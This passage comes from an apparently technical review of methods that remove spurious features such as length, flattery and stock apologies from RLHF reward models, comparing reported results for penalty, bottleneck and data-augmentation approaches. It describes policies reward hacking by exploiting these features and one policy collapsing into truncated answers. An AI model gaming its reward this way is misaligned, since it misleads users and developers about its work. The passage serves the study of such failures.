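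The condition follows from Wang and colleagues' causal graph, in which the part of an answer that the feature does not influence is independent of the feature. An invariant score depends only on that part, so it is independent of the feature. However, as they acknowledge, a score can be independent of the feature without being invariant. For example, a classifier that rewards disclaimers on medical questions and penalizes them on legal ones is not invariant, but its scores for answers with and without disclaimers can still have the same distribution.

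Independence isn't always necessary either. Apologetic answers are safer on average because most of them are refusals. Suppose 90% of apologetic answers are safe, against 30% of the others. A perfect classifier that scores safe answers 1 and unsafe answers 0 would average 0.9 on the first group and 0.3 on the second. This classifier violates independence even though it is invariant to apologies, and penalizing the violation would push it to ignore content.

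Wang and colleagues also tried a conditional variant, which compares scores separately among the chosen answers and among the rejected ones. The perfect classifier passes this test if annotators chose the safe answers and rejected the unsafe ones, because it then gives all answers within each group the same score.

### The discrepancy penalty

To turn independence into a loss, Wang and colleagues sort the answers into $M$ bins by the value of the feature. A planted phrase needs two bins, for present and absent. For length they tried 10, 20 and 30. They then measure how much the score distributions of two bins differ, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For distributions $P$ and $Q$ its square is

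$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}\,k(r,r')+\mathbb{E}\,k(s,s')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(r,s),$$

where $r,r'$ are independent scores from $P$, $s,s'$ are independent scores from $Q$, and $k$ is a kernel, a function that is large when two scores are close. With a Gaussian kernel, the discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so it registers differences in spread as well as in the average. The full loss adds up the discrepancies over all pairs of bins:

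$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}+\lambda\sum_{m,m'}\mathrm{MMD}^2(P_m,P_{m'}).$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy on the labels the developer will give up for independence. The score may still rise with length within a bin. Narrower bins limit this, but each holds fewer answers. With 30 bins and the batches of 128 pairs that the researchers used, a bin holds about nine answers per training step, which makes the estimate noisy.

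### Results after reinforcement learning

To test flattery, Wang and colleagues planted the spurious feature themselves. Each prompt contained a question and the user's tentative answer, which was correct. They put "Yes, you are right." before the preferred answer 80% of the time and before the rejected answer the other 20%. They trained policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. The policy trained with the ordinary reward model used the phrase in all 50 answers on 92.67% of prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced this to 62.64%, and the conditional penalty reduced it to 19.78%.

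The drop is large, but the measure exaggerates how much rarer the phrase became. If every answer contained the phrase independently and with the same probability, 92.67% would correspond to a probability of 99.8% per answer, and 19.78% to 96.8%. Prompts surely differ, so the phrase may have become much rarer than that, but the published percentages don't show how much. They also don't include the starting policy, which already tended to open with the phrase, so the penalty may have removed this tendency or only kept PPO from strengthening it. The experiment measures how often a policy writes a phrase that the researchers planted and named in advance. Because the user was right in these prompts, the phrase was true, so writing it less often doesn't show that the policy's answers became more honest.

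The comparison on length, a natural bias, was more demanding. Wang and colleagues trained 60 policies with the causal penalty and 56 without it, varying the strength of the KL penalty in both groups. The second group also included runs with an explicit length penalty, the usual remedy. The causal models gave a better trade-off between length and win rate against the starting policy. This is evidence of a real gain, although length was again the feature the researchers had chosen to correct.

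The third test showed overcorrection. The researchers trained policies to label reviews as positive or negative, using data in which every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food. On IMDB film reviews, the conditional penalty reduced the average bias toward one label when a concept was present from about 18 points to 6, but it also reduced accuracy on those reviews from 73.9% to 57.6%, not far above guessing. The unconditional penalty left more bias, about 12 points, but raised accuracy to 88.0%. On Yelp restaurant reviews, the conditional variant did best on nearly every measure, with about 98.6% accuracy against 70.1% for the ordinary model. Neither variant is reliably better, and a low bias score alone is a poor guide because a policy that guesses at random also has no bias.

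### A separate head for length

*ODIN* (2024) handles length by changing the classifier's architecture. It jointly trains two linear heads on the same features to predict rewards, with one head trained to correlate with length and the other trained not to. The first head can account for length's effect on the labels, so the second does not have to. The developer discards the length head before reinforcement learning, so the policy receives only the score that is meant to reflect content.

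*ODIN* reports that this almost eliminates the correlation between reward and length and significantly improves the policy. Zero correlation is weaker than the independence the discrepancy penalty aims for. A score that peaks at medium length and falls equally on both sides can be uncorrelated with length and still push a policy toward medium length.

Yang and colleagues compared both methods on mathematics problems. They grouped correct solutions by length and measured the standard deviation of the average normalized reward across groups. It was 0.12 for ODIN and 0.09 for the discrepancy penalty. Their own method, CausalRM, reached 0.03 without any information about which feature to remove.

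### Filtering information without naming a feature

CausalRM builds on an earlier method. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, proposed passing each answer through an information bottleneck, a narrow and noisy channel that makes the classifier economize on what it uses. The encoder turns an answer into a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each of a set of latent variables. It adds noise accordingly, and a small network computes the reward from the noisy values. The loss combines the usual preference loss with $\beta$ times the KL divergence between these latent distributions and a standard normal one (this $\beta$ is again a separate coefficient). Each latent variable costs

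$$\tfrac12\left(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\log\sigma^2\right)$$

nats. The cost is zero when $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$ for every answer, in which case the variable carries no information.

The KL term is meant to discard information that is irrelevant to preferences, but it penalizes all information about the answer, and spurious features also predict the preference labels. The classifier therefore keeps the features that predict labels well relative to the amount of information they require. It may keep a stock apology, which is easy to encode, and discard a subtler sign of quality.

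Miao and colleagues tested InfoRM in simulation, following Gao and colleagues' approach. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold model, trained proxies of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and flipped 25% of the labels in one version of the data. With an ordinary proxy, the gold score fell late in training as KL divergence grew. With InfoRM, proxy and gold scores both kept rising. A KL penalty helped the ordinary proxy up to a point, but none of the settings tested matched InfoRM. Flipped labels are random noise, though, and resisting noise is different from resisting a feature that consistently predicts the labels.

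Results with real preference data are more mixed. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, the extended version of the work, compared policies on four base models with GPT-4 as the judge. For Qwen2.5-7B on prompts that test harmlessness, the InfoRM policy won 69.7% of comparisons against the ordinary policy and lost 5.9%. Against a policy trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty, it won 29.7% and lost 37.8%. On helpfulness, it won 62.1% against that same policy and lost 14.7%. In this case, the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point, therefore worked better than InfoRM for harmlessness but worse for helpfulness.

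During reinforcement learning, the extended version also penalizes answers whose latent variables are far from those of the starting policy's answers, because answers that GPT-4 had flagged as reward hacking tended to be far from them. With this penalty, InfoRM won the harmlessness comparison 33.9% to 27.1%. Part of this protection comes from restraining the policy rather than from scoring answers better.

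### Separating causal from non-causal factors

CausalRM divides the latent variables into two groups: 128 causal variables $z^c$, which should contain everything that matters for the reward, and 512 non-causal variables $z^{nc}$, which should hold the rest. Four parts of the training enforce the division:

- A linear reward head computes the score from $z^c$ only.
- A bottleneck like InfoRM's limits the information in each group.
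- A decoder reconstructs the backbone's original vector $h$ from both groups together, so that information left out of $z^c$ has to go into $z^{nc}$.
- An adversarial head tries to predict the preference labels from $z^{nc}$, while the encoder learns to make this impossible.

The last part uses gradient reversal. During the backward pass of training, the gradient from the adversarial head changes sign before it reaches the encoder. The same step then makes the head better at finding preference information in $z^{nc}$ and makes the encoder better at removing it. The encoder minimizes

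$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}}+\lambda_c\mathcal{K}_c+\lambda_{nc}\mathcal{K}_{nc}+\lambda_{\mathrm{rec}}\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2-\lambda_{\mathrm{adv}}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}},$$

where $\mathcal{K}_c$ and $\mathcal{K}_{nc}$ are the bottleneck costs, $\hat h$ is the reconstruction and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the adversarial head's preference loss.

If apologies predict the labels, the adversarial term pushes them out of $z^{nc}$, where they belong, and the preference loss draws them into $z^c$. The loss does not distinguish a feature that predicts the labels because annotators valued it from one that predicts them by coincidence. Only the bottleneck on $z^c$ discourages encoding the coincidental feature, and it also discourages encoding the valued one.

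CausalRM lost little accuracy when a spurious phrase was planted in its training data. Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected answers, then tested on data in which the phrase was equally common in both. Compared with training on clean data, the ordinary model lost 11.4 points of accuracy on test data from the same source, InfoRM lost 4.0 and CausalRM lost 1.7. The bottlenecks seem to have contributed most to CausalRM's robustness. Removing the adversarial head lowered its accuracy on this test from 70.6% to 67.3%, but without either bottleneck it fell to 46.0%, worse than chance.

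The mathematics experiments provide the best evidence on true reward, because the correctness of a final answer doesn't depend on a judge's taste. Yang and colleagues used PPO to train policies from a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics. Their baselines included GoalRM, which adds a contrastive loss to ordinary reward modelling but does not try to remove spurious features. The table shows results on GSM8K and MATH, the two problem sets that match the training data, and on a test in which they replaced the final answer of a correct solution with a wrong one.

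| Classifier | Pairs ranked correctly | Policy's accuracy after PPO | Reward falls when the answer is made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 66.9% | – |
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 67.8% | 65.0% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% | 70.1% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% | 29.1% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% | 86.1% |

CausalRM produced the most accurate policy. During training, its proxy reward and the policy's accuracy followed a consistent trend, while accuracy deteriorated to varying degrees under the other classifiers. However, GoalRM achieved 4.7 points of the 6.2-point improvement over the ordinary classifier without using causal factors. The remaining 1.5-point difference is based on three runs per method, with standard deviations of about half a point.

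### Why the policy trained on InfoRM collapsed

InfoRM ranked pairs almost as accurately as the ordinary classifier (66.1% correct versus 67.9%), but the policy optimized against InfoRM was 20 points less accurate. On five other sets of problems, the two classifiers differed by only half a point in ranking accuracy, while their policies differed by 33 points in accuracy. GoalRM ranked pairs slightly worse than InfoRM on those sets, but its policy solved 88.5% of the problems, compared with 49.9% for InfoRM's policy.

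Yang and colleagues traced the collapse to the format of the answers. The prompts asked for the final answer in a box, but as training went on, the InfoRM policy often wrote truncated or incomplete solutions with no boxed answer for the automatic grader to mark. Some of the reasoning may have been sound, so the policy's mathematical ability may have fallen less than its accuracy. Still, these solutions failed to give the requested answer, and the proxy reward did not reflect that failure.

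The test with altered answers helps explain why. Making a correct answer wrong lowered InfoRM's reward in only 29.1% of cases, so its score depended little on the final answer. The baselines also tended to give longer solutions lower rewards. Such a score gives a policy little reward for finishing a solution and can reward it for stopping early. Ranking pairs does not expose this weakness if most pairs contain two finished solutions that also differ in other ways. The bottleneck seems to have overcorrected by discarding the final answer, the one feature that determined whether a solution was right.

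A weaker bottleneck might have preserved the final answer, so this result doesn't show that information bottlenecks always discard it. Yang and colleagues ran InfoRM with a KL coefficient of 0.1, following a recommendation from the InfoRM paper, whose experiments were on dialogue and summarization. The corresponding coefficient in CausalRM was 0.001. If both refer to the bottleneck, InfoRM's was a hundred times as strong. Yang and colleagues describe even 0.01 as an extreme value at which CausalRM's accuracy degrades.

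The same doubt applies to their evidence that the improvement comes from splitting the latent variables. In an ablation (a version with one component removed), they replace the two groups of latent variables with one. Its accuracies exactly match those of the InfoRM baseline on all seven sets of problems, so the two are probably the same model. If so, the ablation may differ from the full model in the strength of the bottleneck as well as in the split.

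InfoRM's policy did not collapse in dialogue. CausalRM's policy beat it by 45.5% to 16.9% on prompts like those in training, but beat the ordinary classifier's policy by a wider margin, 54.8% to 12.1%. The collapse is therefore compatible with the published successes. The same bottleneck setting can filter out noise in one task and remove the decisive feature in another.

### Rewarding answers that fit the prompt

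Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, try to strengthen a relevant feature instead of suppressing spurious ones. They reason that an answer that addresses a prompt should contain enough information to reconstruct what the prompt asked. Using four different answers to each prompt, they train a linear decoder to predict the prompt's embedding (a vector that represents its meaning) from a representation of the answer. Stylistic quirks vary among the four answers and tend to average out, while the shared intent remains.

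The squared reconstruction error $s$ then enters the preference loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_w-r_l+k\,(s_w-s_l)\big),$$

where $w$ and $l$ mark the preferred and rejected answers. If the preferred answer has the lower error, the added term is negative, and the classifier has to separate the two scores further to reach the same loss. At the optimum, the new reward is the ordinary reward minus $k$ times the error.

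The decoder chose the original answer over a longer or more flattering rewrite in 87.7% of cases. It did no better than chance at choosing between preferred and rejected answers, so the decoder's error adds information that the labels don't contain. A 9-billion-parameter classifier's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. The effect on optimized answers was small. With best-of-8 sampling, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 48.3% to 49.9%, and the unadjusted win rate stayed at 41.0%. This is a very mild test, because best-of-8 sampling produces at most about 1.2 nats of KL divergence. Under stronger optimization pressure, a policy could perhaps lower the decoder's error by restating the question.

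The method is poorly suited to safety classifiers, because complying with a harmful prompt matches its intent better than a good refusal does. Lu and colleagues list this as a limitation and switch the extra term off in extreme cases, about 7% of their training data. Accuracy on safety still fell from 89.7% to 88.2% for the larger classifier and from 83.2% to 79.1% for one with 2 billion parameters.

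### When the relevant factors can be identified

All of these methods depend on training to find the right division between relevant and spurious features. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) is about when the data determine that division. They assume that hidden variables generate each answer and seek conditions under which a learner can recover the non-spurious ones, up to a change of coordinates that loses no information.

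Their first theorem covers the case in which the developer can observe a surrogate for the spurious feature, such as length. It mainly requires that changing the surrogate changes the probability of every event that involves the spurious variables. If a spurious variable had the same distribution at every length, the model could not link it to length. Under this condition, a model that perfectly fits the data recovers all the hidden variables that are independent of the surrogate. The method again treats any variable that depends on the surrogate as spurious, so if longer answers are more comprehensive, it discards comprehensiveness along with the padding.

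The second theorem needs no surrogate, but it requires several annotators whose judgments each depend linearly on some of the hidden variables. If the annotators vary enough, a learner can recover the variables that influence all of them. These are the relevant variables if every annotator responds to all the relevant ones and no spurious variable influences every annotator. The second condition is hard to meet for the most familiar biases. For example, if all annotators slightly overvalue length, a learner cannot tell from their labels that length is spurious.

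Yang and colleagues prove a similar theorem for CausalRM. The theorem assumes several environments that differ only in their spurious features, and a representation whose distribution is the same in all of them. Their training loss has no term that compares environments, so the theorem gives conditions under which the division would be correct but does not show that training satisfies them.

Ng and colleagues tested their method on planted biases, using small classifiers, and did not optimize a policy against them. When they varied how well a flattering phrase predicted the correct answer, their classifier's worst accuracy was 63%, compared with 54% for Wang and colleagues' penalty and 47% for an ordinary classifier. In a second test, with a planted link between sentiment and product features, their classifier's worst accuracy was 60%. The penalty got 34%, barely better than the ordinary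 classifier's 31%, and both were below the 49% that random scores got. Even a perfect guarantee would apply only to answers like those in the training data, and optimization produces other kinds of answers.

### Optimization pressure and untargeted features

Most of the policy experiments held the training recipe constant, but optimization pressure could still differ between policies. Wang and colleagues varied the KL coefficient between 0.003 and 0.1 in their length experiments, but their penalty on the discrepancy between bins probably shrinks all score differences, since that is one way to reduce the discrepancy. Shrinking the scores has the same effect as a stronger KL penalty, so some of the reduction in length or flattery could come from policies that had moved less overall. Yang and colleagues normalized the rewards during PPO, which removes differences in overall scale, but they tracked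 accuracy over the course of training, and two policies at the same step may have different KL divergences.

The runs were also short, with one pass over the prompts in most cases and two in the flattery experiment. Training against the ordinary classifier still lowered the policy's accuracy on MATH, the harder of the two problem sets, from 53.3% to 50.1%, while training against CausalRM raised it to 56.1%. CausalRM's proxy reward and accuracy had not yet diverged by the end of training, so the experiment doesn't show when its true reward would peak, or that the peak would come much later.

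Untargeted features received little attention. Wang and colleagues counted only one planted phrase, so they could have missed a policy that stopped writing it but flattered users in other words. In a separate experiment on demographic discrimination, their penalty cut the average measured bias from 0.121 to as little as 0.058, while the policy's general win rate against the ordinary one hardly changed.

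Accuracy in mathematics falls whenever exploitation leads to fewer correct answers, even if the exploited feature was not targeted by the debiasing. Safety has no equally objective measure. On harmlessness prompts, CausalRM's policy beat the ordinary one by 55.9% to 13.2% when judged by the language model Qwen3-Max, and by wide margins when judged by two other language models. Such judges can also be biased toward apologies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a correct final answer.

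## Breaking the spurious correlation in the training data

Data augmentation changes the training data instead of penalizing the classifier's latent representations. It adds pairs of answers in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label, then trains the classifier in nearly the usual way. Its main appeal is that it might also work on spurious features nobody has identified.

### Answers borrowed from other prompts

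The simplest way to break the correlation needs no new text. In *RRM* ("robust reward model"), Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) draw a causal graph with two routes from a pair of answers to the preference label. One runs through a contextual signal, which is how much better one answer meets the prompt than the other. The other runs through an artifact, such as length, bold type or a stock opening, which depends on the two answers but not on the prompt. They aim to remove the arrow from the artifact to the label.

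To break the correlation between artifact and label, Liu and colleagues take a prompt with its preferred and rejected answers and add the four answers from two other randomly chosen examples. The six answers form 15 pairs, one of which is the original. In eight pairs, only one answer belongs to the prompt, and it is labeled as preferred even if annotators rejected it in the original comparison. In the remaining six, neither answer belongs to the prompt, and the pair is labeled a tie.

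Suppose 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones open with "Sure". In the eight mixed pairs, the winner is a formerly rejected answer as often as a preferred one, so half of the winners and half of the losers open with "Sure". The word no longer predicts the label in these pairs. In the tied pairs, a classifier that still rewards the word has a higher loss.

Many of the new pairs are too easy for a reward model to learn anything from. Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on half of them and kept those where its predicted probability differed from the label by at least 0.2. About a third remained, and adding them enlarged the training set from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

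### Where cross-prompt pairs fail

The cancellation works only if the feature is equally common across prompts, and apologies are not. Suppose they appear in half of the answers to dangerous prompts but in only 2% of answers overall. When the prompt is dangerous, the winner of a mixed pair then contains an apology half the time and the loser 2% of the time, so the new pairs strengthen the link between apologizing and winning on the prompts that matter most for a safety classifier. On harmless prompts, the new pairs link apologizing to losing. The link may therefore vanish on average, but a classifier that reads the prompt can learn both patterns.

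The labelling rule also mislabels some refusals. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" is as good a reply to one dangerous prompt as to another, but when the refusal comes from a different example, the rule ranks it below harmful instructions that were written for the prompt. Liu and colleagues assume that rejected answers are still acceptable, which is often false in safety data.

The augmentation can leave a spurious correlation in place even for features that don't depend on the prompt. Every added pair contains at least one answer that doesn't fit the prompt, while the original pairs, in which both answers fit, keep the old correlation. A classifier could give a large bonus for fitting the prompt and, only to answers that fit, a small bonus for "Sure". It would rank the added pairs correctly when one answer fits, score both answers equally when neither does, and still use "Sure" to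 predict the original labels. This classifier would fit all of the augmented data while still rewarding the artifact, although Liu and colleagues claim that their augmentation removes the causal arrow from artifact to label. A policy's answers nearly always fit the prompt, so the policy could collect the small bonus nearly every time.

Real classifiers don't seem to exploit this gap fully. Liu and colleagues put "Sure, here is the response:" before 10% of the preferred answers in the training data, then added it at random to the candidate answers in best-of-n selection. The classifier trained with augmentation selected answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary one.

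Still, off-topic answers are probably not where reward models are weakest. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, call RRM's augmentation effective, but they also used RRM to look for bad answers that an ordinary reward model overrates. It found none on 128 prompts, while a policy they trained for this succeeded on every test prompt.

### Results with RRM

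Liu and colleagues used a pairwise classifier, which reads two answers together and outputs the probability that the first is better. Augmentation raised the classifier's average accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs, from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose from 78.5% to 83.9% on safety but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning.

They then optimized policies with best-of-n and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on pairs of answers. The classifier ranked the answers in each pair. The win rates are against GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts, and the adjusted rate corrects statistically for length.

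| Optimization | Classifier | Win rate | Length-adjusted win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | Ordinary | 50.1% | 36.9% | 3,072 |
| Best-of-8 | RRM | 53.2% | 47.7% | 1,770 |
| Best-of-64 | Ordinary | 57.6% | 40.5% | 2,992 |
| Best-of-64 | RRM | 63.0% | 62.8% | 1,770 |
| DPO | Ordinary | 41.1% | 33.5% | 2,416 |
| DPO | ODIN | 37.1% | 48.3% | 1,559 |
| DPO | RRM | 43.3% | 52.5% | 1,723 |

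RRM's answers were much shorter and still won more often before any adjustment for length, so the adjustment doesn't explain the whole gain. RRM's unadjusted lead grew from 3.1 points at $n=8$ to 5.4 at $n=64$. But the ordinary classifier's win rate was also still rising at $n=64$, so the experiment doesn't show what happens once true reward starts to fall.

The tied pairs contributed little. Without them, the DPO policy's length-adjusted win rate fell from 52.5% to 51.7%, and its score on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, rose from 8.31 to 8.44.

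### Asking an oracle what should matter

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, start from the features that should affect the score. Their method, CROME, uses a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, as an oracle whose judgments they treat as correct. Given a prompt and its two answers, the oracle names five attributes that determine the quality of an answer, such as accuracy or completeness. It then rewrites the rejected answer to improve one attribute at a time and the preferred answer to make one attribute worse, with instructions to leave everything else alone. After an automatic check of each edit, they train the classifier to prefer the better version.

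These pairs teach the classifier what to respond to. To teach it what to ignore, Srivastava and colleagues take two answers to the same prompt, often an original and an edited version, and attach them to an unrelated question. Neither answers the new question, so the label is a tie. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores, a tied pair adds

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{tie}}=-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

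to the ordinary preference loss. This is smallest, at $\log 2\approx0.69$, when the scores are equal, and rises to about 1.13 when they differ by 2. (The published formula subtracts this term, which would encourage large differences, but the text makes clear that the intention was to add it.)

The researchers trained on UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 preference pairs, and compared CROME with an ordinary classifier and RRM. CROME scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 81.2% for the ordinary classifier and 82.5% for RRM. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, its accuracy was half a percentage point below the ordinary classifier's. One would expect a small loss there if the classifier had stopped using a correlation present in that data but not elsewhere.

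### Safety under best-of-n

The most relevant results come from WildGuardTest, a set of harmful and harmless prompts. The policy, Gemma 2 9B, wrote $n$ answers to each prompt, and each classifier chose one. A separate safety model judged how many answers to harmful prompts were unsafe and how many harmless prompts the policy had refused.

| $n$ | Unsafe: ordinary | Unsafe: RRM | Unsafe: CROME | Over-refusal: ordinary | Over-refusal: RRM | Over-refusal: CROME |
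|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8% | 32.5% | 32.2% | 7.4% | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| 4 | 36.1% | 35.9% | 34.6% | 7.0% | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| 8 | 38.5% | 38.2% | 36.4% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| 16 | 39.3% | 39.3% | 36.7% | 6.3% | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| 32 | 42.1% | 41.7% | 39.4% | 5.8% | 6.3% | 6.0% |

Srivastava and colleagues emphasize that CROME's advantage over the ordinary classifier grows with $n$, from 0.6 points to 2.7. But answers became less safe under all three classifiers as optimization increased. Between $n=2$ and $n=32$, the unsafe share rose by 9.4 points with the ordinary classifier and by 7.2 with CROME. CROME's rate at $n=32$ matched the ordinary classifier's at $n=16$, so debiasing delayed the rise in unsafe answers by one doubling of $n$ there, or about 0.7 nats. At $n=16$, the delay was between one and two doublings. RRM barely differed from the ordinary classifier.

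Refusals of harmless prompts also became rarer as $n$ grew, which suggests that all three classifiers favour answers that comply. They were trained on general preference data, in which complying is usually right. Compliance is therefore a relevant feature, but rewarding it is harmful on some prompts, and removing a classifier's dependence on style doesn't fix that.

On general prompts, GPT-4 compared the answers selected by CROME with those selected by the ordinary classifier. CROME won 28% of comparisons and lost 14% at $n=4$, and won 45% and lost 22% at $n=32$, with the rest tied. Excluding ties, CROME won about 67% of comparisons at both values of $n$, so it won more often at $n=32$ only because there were fewer ties.

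After three rounds of DPO, CROME's policy had a length-adjusted win rate of 59.9%, compared with 56.2% for RRM's and 52.4% for the ordinary policy. Without the adjustment, the three win rates were within two points of each other, with RRM's slightly ahead. RRM's answers were also longer than the ordinary policy's here, at 3,774 characters compared with 3,572. The large reduction in length that Liu and colleagues observed may therefore depend on their training data or DPO procedure.

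### Rewriting answers to a different length

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) constructs the kind of pair that Wang and colleagues considered too hard to obtain. Kim, Oh and Lee took 50,000 pairs in which the longer answer had won and used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite answers to a different length with the same meaning. If a reward model scores long answer A above short answer B, but scores B higher once A is as short as B, they conclude that A originally ranked higher because of its length. In 47% of the pairs, most of the rewrites reversed the ranking. That rate is not representative of preference data in general, because they selected pairs in which length could be the reason for the ranking.

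In the new training data, B beats the shortened version of A. Kim and colleagues also added pairs in which A beats a version of itself of the same length but with worse content. Both kinds of pairs are meant to teach the classifier to judge content at a fixed length.

The reversed labels are correct only if shortening removes nothing of value. If A lists six precautions and its short version keeps only four, the reversal may reflect the missing precautions, and the new label then penalizes content. Kim and colleagues used a small classifier to check whether each rewrite preserved the meaning. It rejected fewer than 1% of them, so either GPT-4o-mini was very reliable or the check was lenient.

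They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the resulting data. On pairs where people had preferred a much shorter answer, its accuracy rose from 25% to 49%. This removed a strong bias, but accuracy was still no better than chance (50%). On RewardBench, its accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 72% to 49%, and it ended within three points of chance in every category.

The policy still improved. After PPO, its win rate against Llama 2 7B Chat was 32.6%, compared with 28.5% for the policy trained on the original reward model, and its answers were on average a little over half as long. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2%. Brevity alone doesn't explain this, because a policy trained with ODIN wrote answers of similar length and won only 11.3% of the time. The reward model must have distinguished better from worse among the policy's own answers, even though it could not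 do so on RewardBench.

### Features nobody has named

Kim and colleagues targeted a known feature. Srivastava and colleagues say CROME needs no list of spurious features because it learns the relevant features and becomes insensitive to the rest. They tested this on reWordBench, which applies 23 changes that should not affect which answer is better, such as odd spacing, paraphrases and added jailbreak text. CROME had not trained on these changes, yet it was more accurate than RRM on 21 of them, and its average accuracy was 73% against RRM's 64%. This is good evidence that CROME can handle some spurious features without being given a list, but it does not handle all of them. When the change was to append other code to an answer, where it would never run, CROME was 31 points less accurate than RRM.

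CROME's coverage depends first on which attributes the oracle lists. In one published example, the prompt asked for a table with two causes of global warming, and the oracle listed accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. It gave credit under completeness and clarity for acknowledging that the issue is complex, and under format for an introductory sentence. The answer it upgraded for completeness ends with a caveat that starts "It is important to note that", and CROME trains the classifier to prefer that answer. The caveat is true and may be useful here, but a policy can add such a sentence to almost any answer, and an oracle that rewards caveats as much as the annotators do will strengthen the bias. Different oracles also list different attributes. On 50 prompts, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B shared about 3.6 of their five attributes on average.

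### Edits that change more than one thing

Even with the right attributes, an edit may change something else. Reber and colleagues showed this by adding typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measuring how much an initial vowel affected a reward model's score. The true effect should be about zero. When GPT-4o rewrote the reviews to start with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, so the initial vowel appeared to lower the score. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after this rewrite and stayed at −5.6 when a second rewrite restored the initial vowel.

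A classifier can therefore learn to recognize the editor instead of the attribute. CROME's design offers some protection, since the edited answer is labeled as better when the oracle improves it and as worse when the oracle degrades it. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, traces of editing don't predict the label on average. But in the same-length pairs that Kim and colleagues added, which make up just over half of their final data, the edited answer is always labeled as worse, so any regular pattern in GPT-4o-mini's writing becomes a new spurious feature.

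Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that some spurious features change along with the intended attribute. They checked for three side effects and found that CROME's edits had not made winning answers systematically longer or more flattering. They also report that upgraded answers to dangerous prompts were refusals more often than the original preferred answers were, 21% against 17%, and present this as proof that the edits improve safety. The standard deviations were 13 and 9 points, so the difference could easily be noise.

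Reber and colleagues also found signs of overcorrection in a reward model that NCSOFT designed to remove several biases, including one toward length. The double-rewrite estimate suggested that the model's sensitivity to length had improved less than a simple comparison implied, and that the model might have started to penalize complexity.

Naming the feature doesn't guarantee success either. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, and fine-tuned reward models on extra pairs in which the answer with more of the feature loses. On test pairs that differed mainly in one feature, fine-tuning reduced the models' rate of disagreement with the human majority only from 39.4% to 32.5%. The labels on the extra pairs can also be wrong. When only one of two answers in the paper's sample of training data used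 a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, so a classifier that learns to penalize lists would often disagree with them.

### Which neutral pairs help

The tied pairs are meant to make CROME insensitive to everything outside the oracle's list, but the pairs with unrelated questions did not improve its robustness to rewording. On reWordBench, CROME's lead over RRM was 9.2 points with no tied pairs and 8.1 with these pairs added. On RewardBench, adding them raised the lead from 3.5 points to 5.4.

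A different kind of tied pair worked better on reWordBench. The oracle rewrote the rejected answer to match the preferred one in content but kept its style, and the lead over RRM grew to 12.5 points. Both answers in such a pair fit the prompt, so a classifier can't get the tie right by ignoring style only in off-topic answers, as it can with cross-prompt pairs. But these pairs again depend on accurate rewriting, and Srivastava and colleagues found that the content often didn't match perfectly.

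Both kinds of tied pair can vary only the features that appear in the existing answers or that the oracle happens to introduce, but optimization may lead a policy to other features.

### Information from the oracle

The oracle in CROME adds judgments that weren't in the preference data, so the upper limit that Aouad and colleagues derived for a fixed number of comparisons doesn't apply.

Srivastava and colleagues argue that CROME does more than copy its oracle, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini scored 85.0% on RewardBench when used directly as a judge, while the much smaller classifier trained with its help scored 87.9%. But that classifier also learned from the UltraFeedback labels, and combining two sources of information can give better results than using either one alone. The quality of the oracle does matter, since replacing Gemini with the weaker Gemma 3 27B lowered accuracy on reWordBench from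 73.1% to 67.9%.

They also gave RRM 50% more preference data to match CROME's budget, which made almost no difference. This rules out the amount of data as the explanation, but not the oracle's knowledge. A more informative control would be an ordinary classifier trained on the same number of pairs, ranked by the oracle without attributes or targeted edits.

The safety results suggest that much of CROME's gain comes from the oracle's knowledge. With UltraFeedback, which has relatively few dangerous prompts, CROME raised accuracy on RewardBench's safety pairs from 77.5% to 87.1%, removing 43% of the errors. With 20,000 prompts from the Skywork collection, which includes dedicated safety data, the ordinary classifier reached 88.7% and CROME reached 91.4%, removing 24% of the errors. A developer who already has good safety labels therefore probably has less to gain from CROME.

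## Removing a bias from a classifier that is already trained

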